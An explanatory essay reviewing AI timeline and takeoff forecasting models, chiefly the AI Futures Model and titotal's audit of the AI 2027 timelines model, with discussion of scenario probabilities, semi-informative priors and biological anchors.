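Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE had already modeled how AI speeds up its own development. Both start with the computing power needed to train AGI, which they estimate by comparison with the human brain, as the older "biological anchors" forecast did. They divide AI research, including work on chips, into many tasks. AI can do 20% of the tasks at one level of development and all of them at a higher level. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and produces better AI, which can take over still more. The gap between the two levels is therefore an important input. If it is small, the last human researchers become unnecessary soon after AI starts to make a serious difference.

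With its original settings, Davidson's model gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the model's median with newer data falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so new measurements moved the date by about a decade without a change in the model's structure. GATE's median settings give 2034.

### The AI Futures Model, step by step

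The December 2025 model keeps this feedback loop but uses METR's trend instead of the comparison with the brain. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company trains with four times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold.

The modellers convert METR's time-horizon trend from calendar time to effective compute, then extend it to the horizon they require for full coding automation. They call an AI that reaches this horizon an Automated Coder. The model uses the time horizon only for this step. If investment slows, effective compute grows more slowly and the Automated Coder arrives later, whereas a trend in calendar time would give the same date.

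One reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* challenged this step, arguing that a straight line in calendar time would have predicted progress in computer chips better than a line that tracked investment. Another replied that in Nagy and colleagues' 2013 comparison of 62 technologies, cumulative production was a slightly better predictor than time.

The other challenge concerns superexponential growth. The horizon may go to infinity because of how METR defines it, without AI becoming any more useful for research. In that case, the curve should not make the forecast date for the Automated Coder much earlier. The modellers answered that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace coders. The two sides disagree about what the horizon measures, and more data on the trend would not settle that.

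As effective compute rises, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, reaching 100% at the Automated Coder milestone. Until then, the tasks that still need humans slow down the rest of the work. Adding more coders in parallel also brings diminishing returns. In the default settings, having a hundred times as much coding labour helps about as much as making coders work ten times faster.

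Faster coders still need computing power to run their experiments. A reader's summary of the model gives the rule for combining the two:

experiments = (a × computing power^ρ + (1 − a) × coding speed^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *a* is the weight on computing power, and ρ is about −0.155, which means that each input is worth less when the other is scarce. For illustration, if both inputs have equal weight and computing power is fixed, coding ten times faster yields only about 2.9 times as many experiments. A hundredfold increase in coding labour therefore produces less than a threefold increase in research.

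**Adding research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. AIs' taste improves as effective compute grows, and they replace each human they surpass. The effect is small while AIs are replacing only the weakest researchers and becomes large when they overtake the best.

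**Closing the loop.** Research effort is taste multiplied by experiments. It makes software more efficient, but good ideas become harder to find:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

In Lifland's median settings, β is about 0.315, so each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 20% unless research effort rises. More efficient software raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste, and the cycle starts again.

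The modellers track five milestones along the way.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Match the best human researcher's taste and make human researchers unnecessary |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
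| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Whether the takeoff speeds up by itself depends on whether taste improves fast enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that taste improves by *m* doublings for each doubling of effective compute, while computing power and coding stay fixed. The growth rate then changes in proportion to efficiency^(m − β), so progress accelerates only if *m* is greater than β. Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. At the median *m* of about 0.248, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If *m* were just over a quarter higher, the doublings would get shorter.

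Uncertainty about *m* is far larger than that. In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings, the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shrink at least as fast as in the AI 2027 model. Growing computing power can produce a quick takeoff even without this effect. The model's estimate was a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out how AI would help design and make chips and how it would affect the wider economy.

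### Why the date moved by years

With Lifland's median settings, the new model gave December 2031 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. The old time horizon extension had given January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the curve, so the date moved three to five years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
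| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Revised settings, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | 1 year |

The AI Futures Project attributes only 0.6 years of the delay to horizons growing more slowly than it expected. Most of the delay came from better modelling. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, so if AI doubled research speed, software would improve twice as fast forever. The modellers had not noticed this assumption. They had also overestimated how much AI would help before it could replace coders. A bug caused about half of that overestimate, and their choice of method caused the rest.

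Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's because he had distrusted the old model. He had put his median for the superhuman coder at 2030, while the benchmarks-and-gaps method gave December 2028. His new median is mid-2032 for the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone. People who had accepted the old model's date had to revise their forecasts more than he did.

### Finding the assumption that carries the date

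Sarma and colleagues call for independent stress tests of influential AI models, including transparent sensitivity analyses. The basic technique is to change one input, hold the rest fixed and see how far the date moves. In Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the Automated Coder arrives in 2029. When he replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth, it arrived in 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to four months, it arrived in 2030.

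According to the reader who summarised the model, the date of the Automated Coder is most sensitive to three inputs: the shape of the growth curve, the present doubling time and the horizon required for an Automated Coder. The time from then to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. Someone who disputes the date of full coding automation can therefore leave research taste for later, even if its numbers look doubtful.

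An input's large effect on the forecast date is a concern only if the input is also poorly known. METR's tests constrain the doubling time, though its recent acceleration leaves it open to dispute. The modellers had to use their judgement to set the horizon an Automated Coder needs, because no such AI existed at the time to measure. One of them agreed with a reader that 125 years was "complete overkill" and had set his own figure lower. Another reader defended a high figure as an allowance for the unwritten knowledge that real jobs require. The future shape of the curve is also a judgement. These two inputs have a large effect on the date and the least data behind them.

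The evidence for the takeoff forecast is even weaker. One check on the assumptions about research taste was a survey of 12 people. The 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour ran from 2 to 201 times the present rate. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate uplift, meaning how much more productive coders are with AI than without it, but he did not have the series of good studies over several years that this would require.

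Changing one input at a time can mislead when the inputs are related. Kokotajlo doubted that he should have kept the required horizon fixed when he switched to exponential growth, because the switch changes what a horizon means. The modellers therefore also run simulations that draw all the inputs at once, and link those they expect to move together. Among the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a feedback loop stronger than the old model's median, about twice the share among all simulations. If the modellers are right to link the inputs, an early date should make a reader think a fast takeoff is more likely.

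It is also hard to infer a model's assumptions from the date it produces. One modeller made each doubling only 1% faster than the last and got an Automated Coder in January 2040. He then restored that setting, lengthened the present doubling time to 9.5 months, and got December 2039. Two people who agree on 2040 may therefore disagree about how AI will progress, and the same observation next year could move their forecasts by very different amounts.

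Measurements of the whole feedback loop have a similar limitation. In December 2025, Lifland's settings implied that AI made software research only 1.1 times faster. Eleven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. But METR measured the pace of all progress, and at a later date, so its estimate doesn't show that 1.1 was wrong when Lifland chose it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside modellers cannot fit their inputs to it.

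In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, used the assessment to examine three links in the loop: from better AI to more research labour, from labour to research effort, and from effort back to better AI. He became much more confident in the first link. A twofold speed-up without a visible bottleneck was also evidence against the view that scarce computing power would soon stop extra labour from helping, though it could still do so later. He argued that if AI had contributed less than METR thought, research effort must be producing more progress than expected. The overall speed-up means that at least one link is stronger than he had believed, but it does not show which.

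Changing a model's inputs cannot reveal a factor that the modellers left out. The old model had no setting for diminishing returns to software research, so a reader could have tried every value of every input without finding one of its most serious errors. Comparing models with different structures is a better way to find such omissions. METR (2026) reported in February that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The simplified version is easier to check, but it shares many assumptions with the original, so agreement between the two would be weaker support than agreement with a model built from a different starting point.

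## Whether the model supports its conclusions

Readers can also find a model's mistakes by checking its code and running it on cases where they know the answer. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal did this with the timelines model published alongside AI 2027, and called the model "bad" in the title of his critique. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo paid him $500 for the mistakes he found. About six months later, they replied in full in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

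Most of the dispute concerns the simpler of the model's two methods, time horizon extension.

### A fixed date for infinity

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with him, gave superexponential growth a probability of 40% to 45%. In that case, doublings shortened by 10% each time, starting from a median of 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, then:

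time for n doublings = T + Tr + Tr² + … + Tr^(n−1) = T(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

As n grows, r^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T / (1 − r). With the model's numbers, this limit is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029, and AI's help with research makes that date earlier. The formula gives no sensible answer after that date. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, he got a number with an imaginary part.

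The present horizon does not appear in T / (1 − r), and the table shows how little it matters for a target of 167 hours (one working month), ignoring AI's help with research.

| Horizon at the start | Months to target if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months to target if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, as in the model | 42 | 28 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 203 | just under 45 |

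An AI with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds could do nothing useful. Yet starting the forecast from that horizon delays it by only 16 months if the doublings accelerate, compared with more than 13 years if they are steady. When a reader ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, it still gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that this result showed a fault in the model.

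The AI Futures Project replied that the experiment changes only the starting horizon, when it should also change how long the first doubling takes. If doublings get shorter as AI improves, a less capable AI must start with longer ones. On the model's curve, an AI with a one-minute horizon would need 6.8 months for its next doubling and 23 months to reach 15 minutes. The date when the horizon becomes infinite would then be 23 months later.

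This answers the nanosecond objection, but the date still depends on just two numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the first doubling time an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months but fixed the reduction at exactly 10%. A reduction of 8% would give a limit of 56 months and 15% would give 30, so the choice of reduction could move the date by more than two years. Lifland added uncertainty to the reduction in an update he dated May 2025.

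titotal also objected that the model treats the present horizon as exactly 15 minutes. This matters much less, because an error by a factor of two is only one doubling, or 4.5 months at most. Zvi suggests a useful rule here: modellers need to justify a choice only if it affects the result.

### Why doublings might get shorter

The AI Futures Project originally offered four reasons to expect superexponential growth, and it has since given up relying on two of them.

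One argument concerned the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, which had reportedly fallen from seven months for GPT-4 to about one month for newer models. The modellers thought this was evidence that progress was accelerating, but titotal showed that it suggests slower progress. If a company releases two models 24 months apart, after holding the older one for seven months and the newer one for one, it finished them 30 months apart. The improvement between them therefore took six months longer than the gap between their releases. Lifland withdrew the argument.

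The modellers had also pointed to the faster growth that METR measured from 2024. titotal answered that this could be a temporary burst or a change to a faster but steady pace. The AI Futures Project now agrees that the speed-up is weak evidence and relies on two conceptual arguments.

The argument from skills is that long tasks depend heavily on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another. Extending an AI's horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than extending it from one minute to two. titotal doubts this, arguing that an amateur with a tutorial can often finish a week-long job but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. He adds that AI developers have far more examples of short tasks to train on. Zvi finds the argument more convincing, reasoning that a person who can reliably sustain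 an effort for a year has solved most of what makes a ten-year effort difficult.

titotal then worked out what the curve implies for very long tasks. With the median settings, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. A company could not add much computing power, data or staff in that time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately. So what would cause the improvement? The argument from skills implies that an AI capable of the shorter tasks would lack very little for the longer ones. Nobody has built such an AI, so this remains a guess.

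The other argument is that AI will eventually have an infinite horizon. titotal found this absurd, because a person with unlimited time could accomplish almost anything. The AI Futures Project answers that the horizon compares AI with people rather than measuring difficulty in itself, so an AI with an infinite horizon only has to succeed often enough at whatever people can do. It also gets more time and computing power for longer tasks.

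Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, its growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then. The AI Futures Project calls this conceivable but expects faster-than-exponential growth to appear earlier. For a forecast of 2027, it has to appear while the horizon is between 15 minutes and the level of a superhuman coder, which Jurkovic put at six weeks and Lifland at ten years.

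Lifland later tested the curve against his own intuitions. He estimated how difficult doublings would be at different horizons, without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks suggested that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, and comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. By his own estimates, a constant 10% reduction puts too much of the acceleration at short horizons. He found no other curve that was as simple and fitted better, so he kept this one but lowered the reduction to 8%. He also now thinks superexponential growth deserved more than the 45% probability he gave it. There is a fairly good case for some acceleration eventually, but the amount and early timing assumed here rest mostly on intuition.

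The 45% given to superexponential growth also affects how the median responds to uncertainty. Lifland gave another 45% to exponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. If nearly all the superexponential simulations reach a superhuman coder before the others do, they supply 45 of the 50 percentage points needed for the median. The other five come from the fastest ninth of the exponential simulations. Adding uncertainty to the exponential case makes that ninth finish sooner, which moves the median earlier. Someone who sees only the median could mistake this added uncertainty for more confidence in an early date.

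### Running the model backwards

A modeller can also run a forecast into the past and compare the results with what happened, a method called backcasting. titotal tried this with the model's estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

In Lifland's median settings, AI makes research on algorithms about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. The code increased the speed by the same proportion at each step, so the halfway value was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Extended to earlier years, the same rule gives values below 1, which would mean that AI slowed researchers down. With Jurkovic's settings, algorithmic progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI sped it up by only 3% to 30%.

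Lifland traced the problem, which a check on 2022 had revealed, to a bug. He had meant to apply the rule only to the part of the speed above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. With that fix, the halfway value is 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87, and the speed can never fall below 1. The fix alone pushed the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

The corrected backcast is close to an average of estimates by six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo. But nobody had measured these past speed-ups, so the comparison shows only that the curve now agrees with what people close to the project believed.

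METR's horizon data allow a more independent test. In the original code, the superexponential version fitted the horizons of older AI systems poorly, while the exponential version fitted them reasonably well. After the correction, the superexponential version fitted much better, and the exponential version did worse on the earliest systems. The AI Futures Project calls the good fit largely luck, because nobody had tested the fit before publication.

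It also gives the oldest measurements little weight, because METR used different tasks for those systems and the modellers find it odd to say that GPT-3 had a time horizon of two seconds. The objection is reasonable, but it weakens the evidence from good fits to those measurements as well as bad ones. The modellers accept this, and treat the past data as weak evidence both for and against superexponential growth.

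### Gaps between the text, the code and the graph

The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from a forecast of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks. In the write-up, the modellers fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and got an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. But titotal read the code and found that it never used the scores. Each forecaster had entered a range by hand: August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic, and September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland.

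titotal at first accused the modellers of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised. He still thought the text made the data look more important than it was. The AI Futures Project replied that the write-up gave a reason for departing from the curve, and that two forecasters could not have got different answers from the same fit. A careful reader could have worked this out, but many would have assumed that a fitted curve fed into the forecast. The project has since added a clarification, and it dropped RE-Bench from its next model.

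The curve also depended on a judgement about its ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve gives little indication of where it will level off. The modellers set the ceiling at 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the best human. When titotal used a program to fit the ceiling to the data, the resulting curve had almost levelled off already and AI never reached human level. Lifland objected that this fit put the ceiling at about 0.5, although METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. His ceiling of 2.0 was more sensible, but it was still his estimate.

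The word "exponential" could mislead. The model adds the effect of AI's help with research to every growth curve, so even the case labelled exponential speeds up in calendar time. The superexponential case also speeds up because long tasks get relatively easier. Some critics suspected double counting. Zvi shared the worry but decided that the two effects were distinct. They are distinct in principle, but a modeller who uses the same recent acceleration as evidence for both would still count it twice.

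The most visible discrepancy was in a graph in AI 2027, which showed METR's measurements beside a curve that climbed to tasks several years long by March 2027. After publication, Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of the graph in which new AI systems landed near the curve. Alexander said the result seemed to support one of their predictions. Kokotajlo said it was consistent with superexponential growth but that it was much too early to judge.

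titotal noticed that the curve did not come from the model. Its caption described doublings that got 15% easier each time, whereas the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that he had made the curve separately, as a rough illustration. He then plotted simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, and the published curve lay at the edge of them. Months later, the team found that the curve did not even match its caption. A bug had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm, which happen far less often than doublings of the horizon.

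The AI Futures Project apologised but argued that the mistake had weakened its own case. The published curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical simulation did. New AI systems that kept up with the curve were therefore ahead of what the model typically predicted, and a correct graph would have made them look like stronger evidence for short timelines. The argument seems right about the direction of the evidence. But the systems mainly showed that horizons were doubling quickly, and provided little evidence about whether the doubling time was shrinking. Nobody could have used the graph to test the model, because the model had not produced it.

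### Six stories for eleven data points

METR's original trend had only 11 data points. When titotal fitted two superexponential curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, the fits were almost indistinguishable. Yet by 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves and gave a plausible justification for each, including reasons to ignore any data that didn't fit. The table shows when each of the six reaches the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required for a superhuman coder.

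| Story | Six weeks (Jurkovic) | Ten years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, including AI's help with research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth has been speeding up gently all along | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
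| Progress soon levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these stories and did not consider them equally likely. The AI Futures Project liked the exercise and wrote that it would have been at home on its own blog. Zvi thought that if anything people were understating the uncertainty.

The two sides agree, then, that the data available in mid-2025 were not enough to choose between these curves. titotal would respond by not making precise forecasts, while Lifland would use arguments about AI's skills to give some curves more weight than others. The table doesn't show that an early date was unreasonable, because the third story reaches Jurkovic's target in mid-2027 without needing superexponential growth. The dates in the first two rows have since passed, or nearly passed, without a superhuman coder.

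### What survived the corrections

Another critic, Peter Johnson, also earned $500 for finding problems in the model. According to the AI Futures Project, correcting all the problems the two critics found, and a few small ones its own team noticed, moved the time horizon method's median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that titotal's criticisms would not significantly change their overall median, but they later added a note that a significant change now seemed plausible.

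A 30% chance is enough to support the claim Kokotajlo and Lifland defend, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, but the model no longer supports the stronger claim that this was more likely than not. Zvi thought the criticisms affected only the timing and not the basic findings, though he added that a difference of one year matters a good deal.

Even the 30% is conditional on the remaining inputs. Correcting the code ensures that the forecast follows from the guess about future doubling times, but it cannot make that guess more accurate.

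### The least bad model

Lifland's main defence is that his model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it exposed his reasoning and let others improve it. The audit is good evidence for the second point, because titotal could find the error in the research speed-up only because the code was public. If Lifland had just announced that he expected a superhuman coder in 2027, the same mistaken belief might have influenced his date and nobody could have found it.

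The economist Tyler Cowen concluded instead that forecasts of this kind need traditional peer review. Zvi replied that titotal's critique was the peer review. But titotal started the critique only after AI 2027 had become famous. Public code makes an audit possible, but most models will never attract someone willing to spend that much spare time auditing them.

Being the best available model is also a weak recommendation if all the alternatives are poor. Zvi agrees that a model has to meet some minimum standard, and thinks this one does. titotal thinks a model needs strong theoretical grounds or a good match with past data before anyone uses it to make decisions, and finds neither here. Zvi considers that a physicist's standard, too strict for forecasting AI. titotal declined to offer his own model, saying it would probably be shaky too. How to make decisions when no model meets titotal's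 standard is a separate question.

Another defence of these models is that they can be useful without being accurate. A former professional technology forecaster argued in the discussion of AI 2027 that people who believe the conclusions of such models tend to regret it. The models are useful because people can change the assumptions and see which conclusions follow. For this purpose, clearly marked guesses may even be better than numbers forced to fit scarce data. For example, the blog post *The practical value of flawed models* disagrees with AI 2027 about the model's most important input, the probability of superexponential growth, because the curve looked suspicious. It still uses the model's code, with that probability set to about zero.

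A counterargument is that a model built from its authors' opinions adds no evidence for those opinions. Jurkovic, Lifland and an outside group, FutureSearch, all supplied inputs to the AI 2027 forecast, and their median dates ranged from 2027 to 2032. A reader who trusts Lifland's judgement and treats his model's output as a further reason to expect AGI soon has counted the same judgement twice. Lifland concedes that he probably tuned the inputs somewhat towards his existing beliefs, and that the number of adjustable inputs is a reason to distrust the result.

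Still, Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in significant part because of the modelling, so it did more than repeat what its authors already thought. A calculation can show that someone's beliefs about doubling times and required horizons are inconsistent with the date they expect, but not which belief they should give up, and it doesn't replace new measurements.

### Drawing the curve by hand

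If judgement determines so much of the answer, a forecaster might leave out the equations. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight began by looking for the best superexponential curve and ended by asking how much value the mathematics added.

In dynomight's alternative, the forecaster takes a chart of past data and draws many possible continuations by hand. The forecast probability of reaching a chosen level by a given date is the share of lines that cross it by then. If someone draws 20 lines on METR's chart and seven reach a one-month horizon by the end of 2028, the probability is 35%. A computer simulation also produces many lines and counts them, but its lines must follow the modeller's formula, while a hand-drawn line can stall for two years and then jump. Readers can also see that a hand-drawn line is a personal judgement.

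The method has its own bias, because people may spread their lines evenly across the page, as if the aim were to cover every possible future. After drawing one line for very fast progress, even someone who thinks that future is by far the most likely feels silly drawing ten more on top of it. A drawing also leaves out causes. If investment in computing power fell by half, a forecaster would have to start again, whereas a model with computing power as an input could give a new date at once.

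Drawing the lines is therefore most useful as a comparison with the model, and a forecaster can do it before seeing the model's output. If the two forecasts agree, the equations may be little more than the forecaster's opinion in mathematical form. If they differ by several years, the forecaster has a reason to look for the assumption that caused the difference.

### Checks a reader can make

To find out whether the code matches the text, a reader can replace some of the data with nonsense and run the model again. If the forecast doesn't change, the data had no direct effect on it. This test would have taken minutes with the RE-Bench data. Readers who don't program can ask which model settings produced a published graph. If the authors cannot name any, the graph is an illustration, and new data points that match it do not confirm the model.

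How well a model fits earlier data is easiest to judge for quantities with a known limit, such as a research speed-up that should never fall below 1. The AI Futures Project made this check easier in its December 2025 model by starting the simulation in 2012. A good fit is stronger evidence if the modellers chose the curve before seeing the data. A reader can approximate that condition by fitting the curve only to data from older AI systems and checking its forecast against newer ones.

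The same exercise works for rival curves, which should have no more adjustable numbers than the original, since extra ones make almost any curve fit. If two curves match the record about equally well but give dates several years apart, the date depends on something other than the record. Forecasters should be able to say what that is, and their argument has to apply to the range the forecast relies on. A reason to expect acceleration at horizons of 1,000 years gives little support to a forecast that requires acceleration at horizons of one week.

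The remaining check is to remove the most doubtful assumption and see how much the forecast changes. In AI 2027's model, that assumption is superexponential growth beyond what AI's help with research would cause. Lifland's updated model from mid-2025 gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, depending on the method. In a reply that Zvi quotes, Lifland said that someone who rejected this extra acceleration but accepted his other choices would still get more than 10%.

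## How much probability a scenario deserves beforehand

For the AI 2027 scenario to come true, China must steal a leading American model, a superhuman coder must then arrive and speed up AI research, and both governments must keep racing as AI becomes more powerful. If a reader gives each of ten such steps an 80% chance, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The usual objection to detailed scenarios is that the whole story is unlikely even though each step sounds plausible.

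The usual reply is that the steps depend on one another. A company that has automated its research will almost certainly run many copies of the AI and use them to build a better one. If each of the first three steps has an 80% chance, and each of the other seven has a 95% chance once those three have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8^3 × 0.95^7, or about 36%.

Both sides multiply the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, but they disagree about the last seven of these probabilities. Pointing out that the steps are connected does not settle the disagreement, because connections could make the overall probability almost anything. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance on its own, the chance of all ten could be anywhere from zero, if at least one step fails in every possible future, to 80%, if they always succeed or fail together.

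Some steps in a scenario become more likely once earlier steps have happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters whether AI might soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. When forecasters assumed that AI already beat human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate was 18%. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the report calls it an increase. If so, the assumption more than doubled their estimate, but 18% is still far below the 95% in the defender's sum.

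Other steps become less likely given the steps before them. In AI 2027's race ending, the US and Chinese governments keep racing after AI has taken over research and alarmed the public. A reader might think governments will generally leave AI companies alone, yet doubt that they would do so in those circumstances.

### Which details have to come true

Defenders also say a scenario represents a family of similar futures. Few readers care whether the stock market rises by 30% or by 20%. If a reader's conclusion depends on only three of the ten steps, each with an 80% chance, the relevant probability is 0.8^3, or 51%.

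How broad a family of scenarios to count depends on the conclusion being drawn. Someone who worries that automated research will advance too fast for humans to control can leave out the theft by China, because that worry doesn't depend on it, but someone who cites the scenario as a reason for better security at AI companies has to include it. People can easily defend a scenario by its broad outline and then draw lessons from its details, but those lessons deserve only the lower probability of the detailed version.

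A family of stories also can't be more likely than its least likely required step. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the forecast published with AI 2027 gave superhuman coders roughly a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, so any family that requires them that year has at most about a 25% chance, however likely the later steps are. If the later steps together had a 50% chance once the coders arrived, the family would have about a 12% chance. A reader can widen the family by letting the coders arrive as late as 2030, but should then check whether the rest of the story still follows with a different president and different leading companies.

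### Dividing a claim until it disappears

Forecasters can also make a claim look too unlikely by dividing it into many stages, a mistake known as the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose a claim deserves a probability of 50% and a forecaster divides it into ten stages. The stages must average about 93% for their product to be 50%. If the forecaster is cautious and gives each stage 85%, the product is about 20%, even though none of the ten estimates looks unreasonable.

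People easily give a scenario's later stages too low a probability because they keep picturing the present world. By the eighth stage, seven uncertain stages have already happened. Whatever made them happen, perhaps that AI research was easier than expected, probably makes the eighth more likely too.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that he had given a 7% chance to AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had not expected AI to master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, so quickly, and he had thought the gap between such problems and new discoveries might be larger. A forecaster who gave each of these two steps a 26% chance and multiplied them would get Todd's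 7%. But the same improvement in mathematical reasoning could make both steps possible, so the forecaster should give the second a much higher chance once AI has achieved the first.

A list of stages also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. The AI assistants in Kokotajlo's 2021 story arrived in reality without the story's Diplomacy stage, so anyone who had multiplied by the probability of that stage would have underestimated how likely the assistants were.

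Dividing the opposite claim into stages too can reveal the problem. For AGI to stay out of reach for ten years, every company must fail to build it in the first year, then in the second, and so on. If each of these ten stages is given an 80% chance, the whole outcome has an 11% chance. A forecaster who also divided "AGI within ten years" into ten steps at 80% would give that 11% as well, although one of the two has to happen. It therefore helps to estimate the whole claim directly before dividing it, and to look for the reason if the two estimates differ.

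### Counting failed years

A direct estimate needs a starting point. In 2021, Tom Davidson looked for one that required almost no knowledge of how AI works. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains his method, which treats AI research as a series of attempts to build AGI, all unsuccessful so far, and estimates how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

The simplest answer is Laplace's rule of succession:

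chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

If each year since the field of AI began in 1956 counts as one attempt at AGI, then 65 failures give a chance of 1/67, or 1.5%, for the next year. But in 1956 the same rule would have given an absurd 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

Davidson let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first attempt, *p*, and how firmly to hold on to it. The second choice is a number of "virtual successes", *v*. After *n* failures:

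chance of success next time = v / (v/p + n)

If *p* is 1/100, then after 100 failures the chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson mostly used one. To choose *p*, he looked at how long people had taken to develop other ambitious technologies, to make inventions that transformed work, and to prove notable mathematical conjectures. The result depends heavily on which of these examples seem comparable to AGI.

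For example, a *p* of 1/300 and 65 failed years give a chance of 1/365 for the next year and about 4% for the next 16. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was also 4% when each calendar year counted as an attempt. It was 8% when each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research counted as an attempt, and 15% when each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system did. The last figure is higher because computing power was growing so fast, and a tenfold increase counts as 231 attempts. Davidson weighted the three versions equally, and his overall estimate was 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.

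He also tried treating AGI as several independent tasks that researchers must all complete. This changed the result little, so dividing a goal into parts does not necessarily make it much less likely.

In 2021, Davidson's method gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, a useful answer to anyone who thought that decades of failure made it a remote possibility. Davidson warned that the method's near-term figures were probably too high because it ignored how far the AI of the time was from AGI. The same omission now makes them too low. The calendar-year version counts 2022 to 2026 as five more failures, even though, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

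### Starting from the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report instead proposed a mechanism. Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford the computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing power that would take, so she used biology as a guide.

According to a review by Epoch AI, Cotra considered several anchors, including the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and all the computation it took for evolution to produce that brain. Other anchors used the number of parameters in the brain or the genome, with different assumptions about how much training each would require. The estimates ran from about 10^24 operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 at the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra weighted each anchor, then forecast when the required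 computing power would become affordable as algorithms improved, hardware got cheaper and companies spent more.
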